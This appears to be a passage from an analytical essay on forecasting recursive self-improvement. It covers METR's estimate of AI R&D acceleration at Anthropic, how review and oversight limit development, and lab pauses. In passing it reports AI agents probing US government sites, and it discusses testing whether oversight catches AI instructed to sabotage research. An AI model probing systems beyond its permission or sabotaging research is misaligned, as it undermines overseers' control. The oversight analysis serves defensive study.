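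The events of 2026 only partly support this worry. Anthropic did not match OpenAI's August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. But 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training after incidents of its own. OpenAI also paused again in September, even though its main rival had not followed it in August.

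Cutting review can slow research down. A fault that a reviewer would have caught in a day can delay a company by weeks if it is found during a large training run. Some oversight is ordinary quality control, and the fastest possible research programme would include it. Oversight is therefore a technical limit up to the point where more checking no longer saves time overall. Any oversight beyond that point is a choice. Nobody knows where that point is, and it probably moves as AI becomes more capable.

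Governments could make part of the choice for companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to act together and for governments to change the laboratories' incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. In September, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

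Outside checks are growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR as the company's first assessors. The assessors work on site under agreed rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. METR also measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

These arrangements bring in more reviewers, but they slow development only if a company has to wait for the results. An auditor who examines last quarter's records adds almost no time to the development cycle. A rule requiring an auditor's approval before staff can use a model would add the full length of the audit, plus any wait for an auditor.

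### Putting a choice into a forecast

Forecasters often give a date that assumes nobody deliberately slows development. That is a legitimate way to isolate the technical question, but readers also need to know how likely a slowdown is. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of no slowdown, the overall chance could be as low as 30 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent only if a slowdown made no difference to the date.

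The equations should include routine review as a minimum time for each cycle, which may shrink as AI takes over parts of the review. They could also include short pauses, by giving each generation some chance of causing one. Pauses have followed incidents, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If half of all generations led to a one-month halt, the average cycle in the worked example would rise from 1.6 to 2.1 months. The chance of a pause could rise with AI's abilities, or fall as safeguards improve.

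A long pause imposed by law or treaty is better treated as a separate scenario, because averaging it with the others would give a date that fits none of them. A median could hide the pause, because a 30 per cent chance of a ten-year ban may move the median by only a few months.

### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automation and its effects, several of which would help estimate these terms. They think three of the oversight metrics are the easiest to start with. Companies could track how researchers divide their time, survey how much AI takes part in major decisions, and list what AI may do with different levels of human approval.

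They think the most useful metric for oversight also takes the most effort to collect. A company would record how often AI-produced code and analysis turn out to have defects, and compare the rates under different amounts of review. If lightly reviewed work had no more defects than thoroughly reviewed work of the same difficulty, the company could shorten its reviews with little increase in defects. They also suggest instructing an AI to sabotage research in a controlled test and measuring how often the oversight system catches it, which would show how much of the review a company could safely hand to AI.

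*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such metrics test whether a system catches bad behaviour, not whether staff understand the research they approve. It adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits on automation. Without such a level, a forecaster can't turn a worsening metric into a predicted delay.

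The list also omits the time a finished model waits for approval, which is the simplest number to use in a forecast. Hours of staff time are a poor substitute, since a review that takes 20 hours of work can delay a model for a month. Companies could record when each model was ready for review, when it passed, and how long the research before it took. Forecasters lose little by leaving review time out if it has been falling as fast as research time. If only research time has fallen, they can get the minimum length of a cycle from the recorded dates.

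## The acceleration measured at Anthropic

Most forecasts of recursive self-improvement depend on a guess about how much AI speeds up AI research. The closest thing to a measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

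A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

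### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points to such an index. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have grown nearly 80-fold a year in the later one.

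| Analysis | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of them.

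The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same trend before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. Much of the evidence for a lasting change therefore comes from a few models that outsiders can't test.

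The AI Futures Project based its figure of 1.7 for AI alone on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The guess is harder to check than the overall pace, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR also thinks that other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credited human research, not AI assistance, with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. The 80 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of AI's contribution to the faster pace in autumn 2026, and is less informative about how that pace began.

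Anthropic had reached a similar number on its own. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

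The figures 1.97 and 2 differ by much less than the uncertainty in either, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation of research as a plausible cause. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such progress or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

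### Chips, staff and money in the same year

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but doesn't show whether Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

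L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. Progress then becomes K times as fast, with labour responsible for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent leaves AI with 44 per cent of the acceleration and attributes 36 per cent to experiment compute.

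This is inferred from what a sensible company would do, not measured. Chips were scarce in 2026, and any that Anthropic moved to experiments had to be newly bought or taken from training or paying customers. The more Anthropic had to give up to get those chips, the less compute it would have moved, and the larger AI's share would be.

The two explanations also imply different gains in productivity. To make software progress three times as fast, researchers would have to be about 7.4 times as productive if experiment compute stayed on its old path, but only three times as productive if compute rose in proportion. Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by publishing how much compute it used for experiments in the two periods.

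One could reasonably credit AI with the extra experiments too, on the grounds that it made them worth running. Experiment compute would then be a responsive input. But if Anthropic supplied that compute by taking chips from other uses, it can increase this way only until those chips run out.

Similarly, coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose a hundredfold within six months, but it can't do so again. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example, only another tenfold increase is possible. After that, OpenAI can expand this input only with more chips or with models that do more work per chip.

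Anthropic's human workforce seems to have contributed less to the change, since Cotra takes it to be growing at about the same rate as before. Revenue growth, by contrast, has sped up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of that increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year.

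METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so readers can't tell which inputs METR examined most closely or how much of each it expected Anthropic to obtain. A finding that chips won't run short would be compatible with Tadepalli's argument, since a company can avoid a shortage by continuing to add experiment compute.

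### From faster staff to faster progress

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, shows that doubling capability progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. For growth in effective compute to double while training compute stays on trend, software has to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds.

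The second step estimates how much more labour the faster software progress would require. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiment compute stays on its previous trend, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra widens this to a range of four to nine times because the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. She describes this as every researcher doing ten times more thinking, reading and writing per day, which a company couldn't match by hiring ten times as many people.

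The same reasoning can test what staff report about themselves. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to three figures for researchers' productivity. The calculation assumes that software previously accounted for half of all progress, that training and experiment compute stay on trend, and that ideas have not yet become harder to find.

| Evidence from Anthropic | Labour uplift | Software progress | Capability progress |
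|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged, second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

METR's figures of 1.9 for the total acceleration and 1.7 for the part due to AI lie between the second and third rows. A pace of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of about five.

The first row starts from Anthropic's finding that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. To estimate the gain in researchers' productivity, METR assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work, productivity rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. Other formulas gave 2.3 to 2.9. Anthropic says that the eightfold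 figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, so 2.8 may be too high. It may also be too low, because it counts no benefit from AI in the half of the job that isn't coding.

### Why staff may overestimate their uplift

In Anthropic's March poll, 130 research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work they did only because AI made it easy.

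Without such a condition, answers can be badly inflated. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's tasks would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, so by that measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to the research, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

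METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. On a question worded the same way for each date, respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 a year earlier and 2 at the time of the survey, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. These answers show steady improvement, without a jump like the one from 4 to 12 within months that Anthropic's staff reported. However, most respondents worked elsewhere, often in universities, and had no access to Anthropic's internal models.

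Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier trial in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points. The sample was not representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

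METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions coarse and the framing poor. It recommended asking managers or productivity researchers about the value their colleagues produce. This could reduce wishful answers, but managers would still have to imagine what their teams would have done without AI.

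Self-reports are therefore weak evidence for the size of the increase, but the benchmark results give some reason to believe that it is real. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers only 1.3 times as productive, the formula behind the table would predict capability progress just 8 per cent faster than before, and something else would have to explain nearly all of METR's estimate.

### Why a doubled rate is not self-sustaining acceleration

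Progress can nearly double in speed without any feedback from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that human researchers at AI companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That speed-up came near the start of METR's baseline period, so the new acceleration comes on top of a pace that had already nearly doubled.

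The gains from reinforcement learning may not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than total compute. METR's finding on training compute makes it unlikely that this faster growth explains all of Anthropic's acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a temporary gain from better training tasks or methods.

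AI assistance can also speed up software progress temporarily. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year because staff and experiment compute keep growing, and that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. A new coding tool then doubles the pace of software progress overnight, but never improves again. Under the law of motion, progress is 1.4 times its original pace after one year and 1.2 times after two, because researchers exhaust the easier ideas sooner. Someone who measured only the first year would see a large acceleration caused by AI, even though AI progress had fed back into research only once.

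Research effort must grow faster to sustain the doubled pace. If doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, effort must grow ninefold a year to keep efficiency growing ninefold instead of threefold. With staff and experiment compute each tripling, AI has to supply the remaining factor of three. Labour has half the weight in this example, so researchers' uplift must rise ninefold every year. Staff reported uplifts of 4 in March and 12 in autumn, which would amount to growth of between sixfold and sevenfold a year if the two figures were comparable.

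Self-sustaining acceleration is even harder to achieve, since it allows no growth in outside inputs. In the same example, with the number of staff and experiments held constant, uplift would have to rise 81-fold a year just to keep the doubled pace. The required increase would be much smaller if better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs. Nobody has observed Anthropic under conditions like these, since its chips, staff and revenue all grew throughout the year.

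METR's published estimate is an average over about twelve months, but whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on how the pace changes within that period and why. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year assumes that the gains compound. A pace that jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there would give much the same average as one that climbed from 1 to nearly 3 and was still rising. Outsiders would need several estimates within the year to tell these cases apart, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of its forecasts.

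Further uplift depends on AI taking over the decisions that people still make. METR reports that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

Anthropic's evidence on models' research judgment is mixed. Its staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. Claude, acting as judge, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

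In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents used 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

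### Lambert's friction and Naam's diminishing returns

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is transforming research but expects the feedback loop to weaken. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he names three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must keep improving their successors, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. He doubts the third most, because adding agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

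Anthropic's gains shrink between code output and capability progress. Eight times as much code becomes an uplift of 2.8 in METR's calculation, and capability progress only 1.4 times as fast in the table. Besides the bottleneck in code review, Anthropic reports more new ideas and tools than its staff can pursue. Losses that stay in proportion weaken the feedback loop but don't stop acceleration if the remaining gain is large enough. Cunningham and colleagues put that threshold at about 15 per cent more research effort for each index point. Lambert's argument depends on the losses growing as AI does more of the work. METR's estimate is evidence that the losses don't yet cancel the gains, but a single year can't show how they would change with a hundred times as many agents.

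Whether the public data show diminishing returns, as the writer Ramez Naam believes, depends on the choice of axes. Each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about the same percentage increase in compute, so the scores flatten when plotted against compute or money on an ordinary scale, even when the trend hasn't changed. They form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They can curve upwards when plotted against time, if companies add compute or improve algorithms at an increasing rate.

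An index point has no natural value either. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the index, so a straight line on the index becomes exponential growth in capability. For a particular use, such as writing reliable code without supervision, the last few points might matter more than all the earlier ones, or hardly at all.

The forecasts already account for ordinary diminishing returns of this kind, through β in the law of motion. To show that a software explosion is less likely than forecasters think, a sceptic would need evidence that each point requires a larger percentage increase in research effort than the last. Public data are a poor test of this, because companies publish scores more readily than research spending and keep their best models internal for months.

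### What forecasters had expected

METR's estimate was higher than several well-informed people had predicted. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A speed-up this large was also very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model.

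Anthropic's estimate had also been cautious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as estimating that AI would double overall progress only if uplift were about ten times what it then observed, or about 40 given an observed uplift of four. Redwood Research objected that a 40-fold acceleration of labour would do much more than double progress, and the formula behind the table gives a factor of about 4.3. If later staff reports of a 12-fold uplift are roughly right, progress doubled at less than a third of the uplift Anthropic had thought necessary.

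These forecasters may have underestimated how productive AI would make researchers, or overestimated how much experiments and other inputs would hold them back. Only correcting the second mistake would change a forecast of what happens with a fixed stock of chips. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the forecasters may also not have expected Anthropic to expand it so quickly. But they were not necessarily far wrong. METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3, which would make Greenblatt's range about right.
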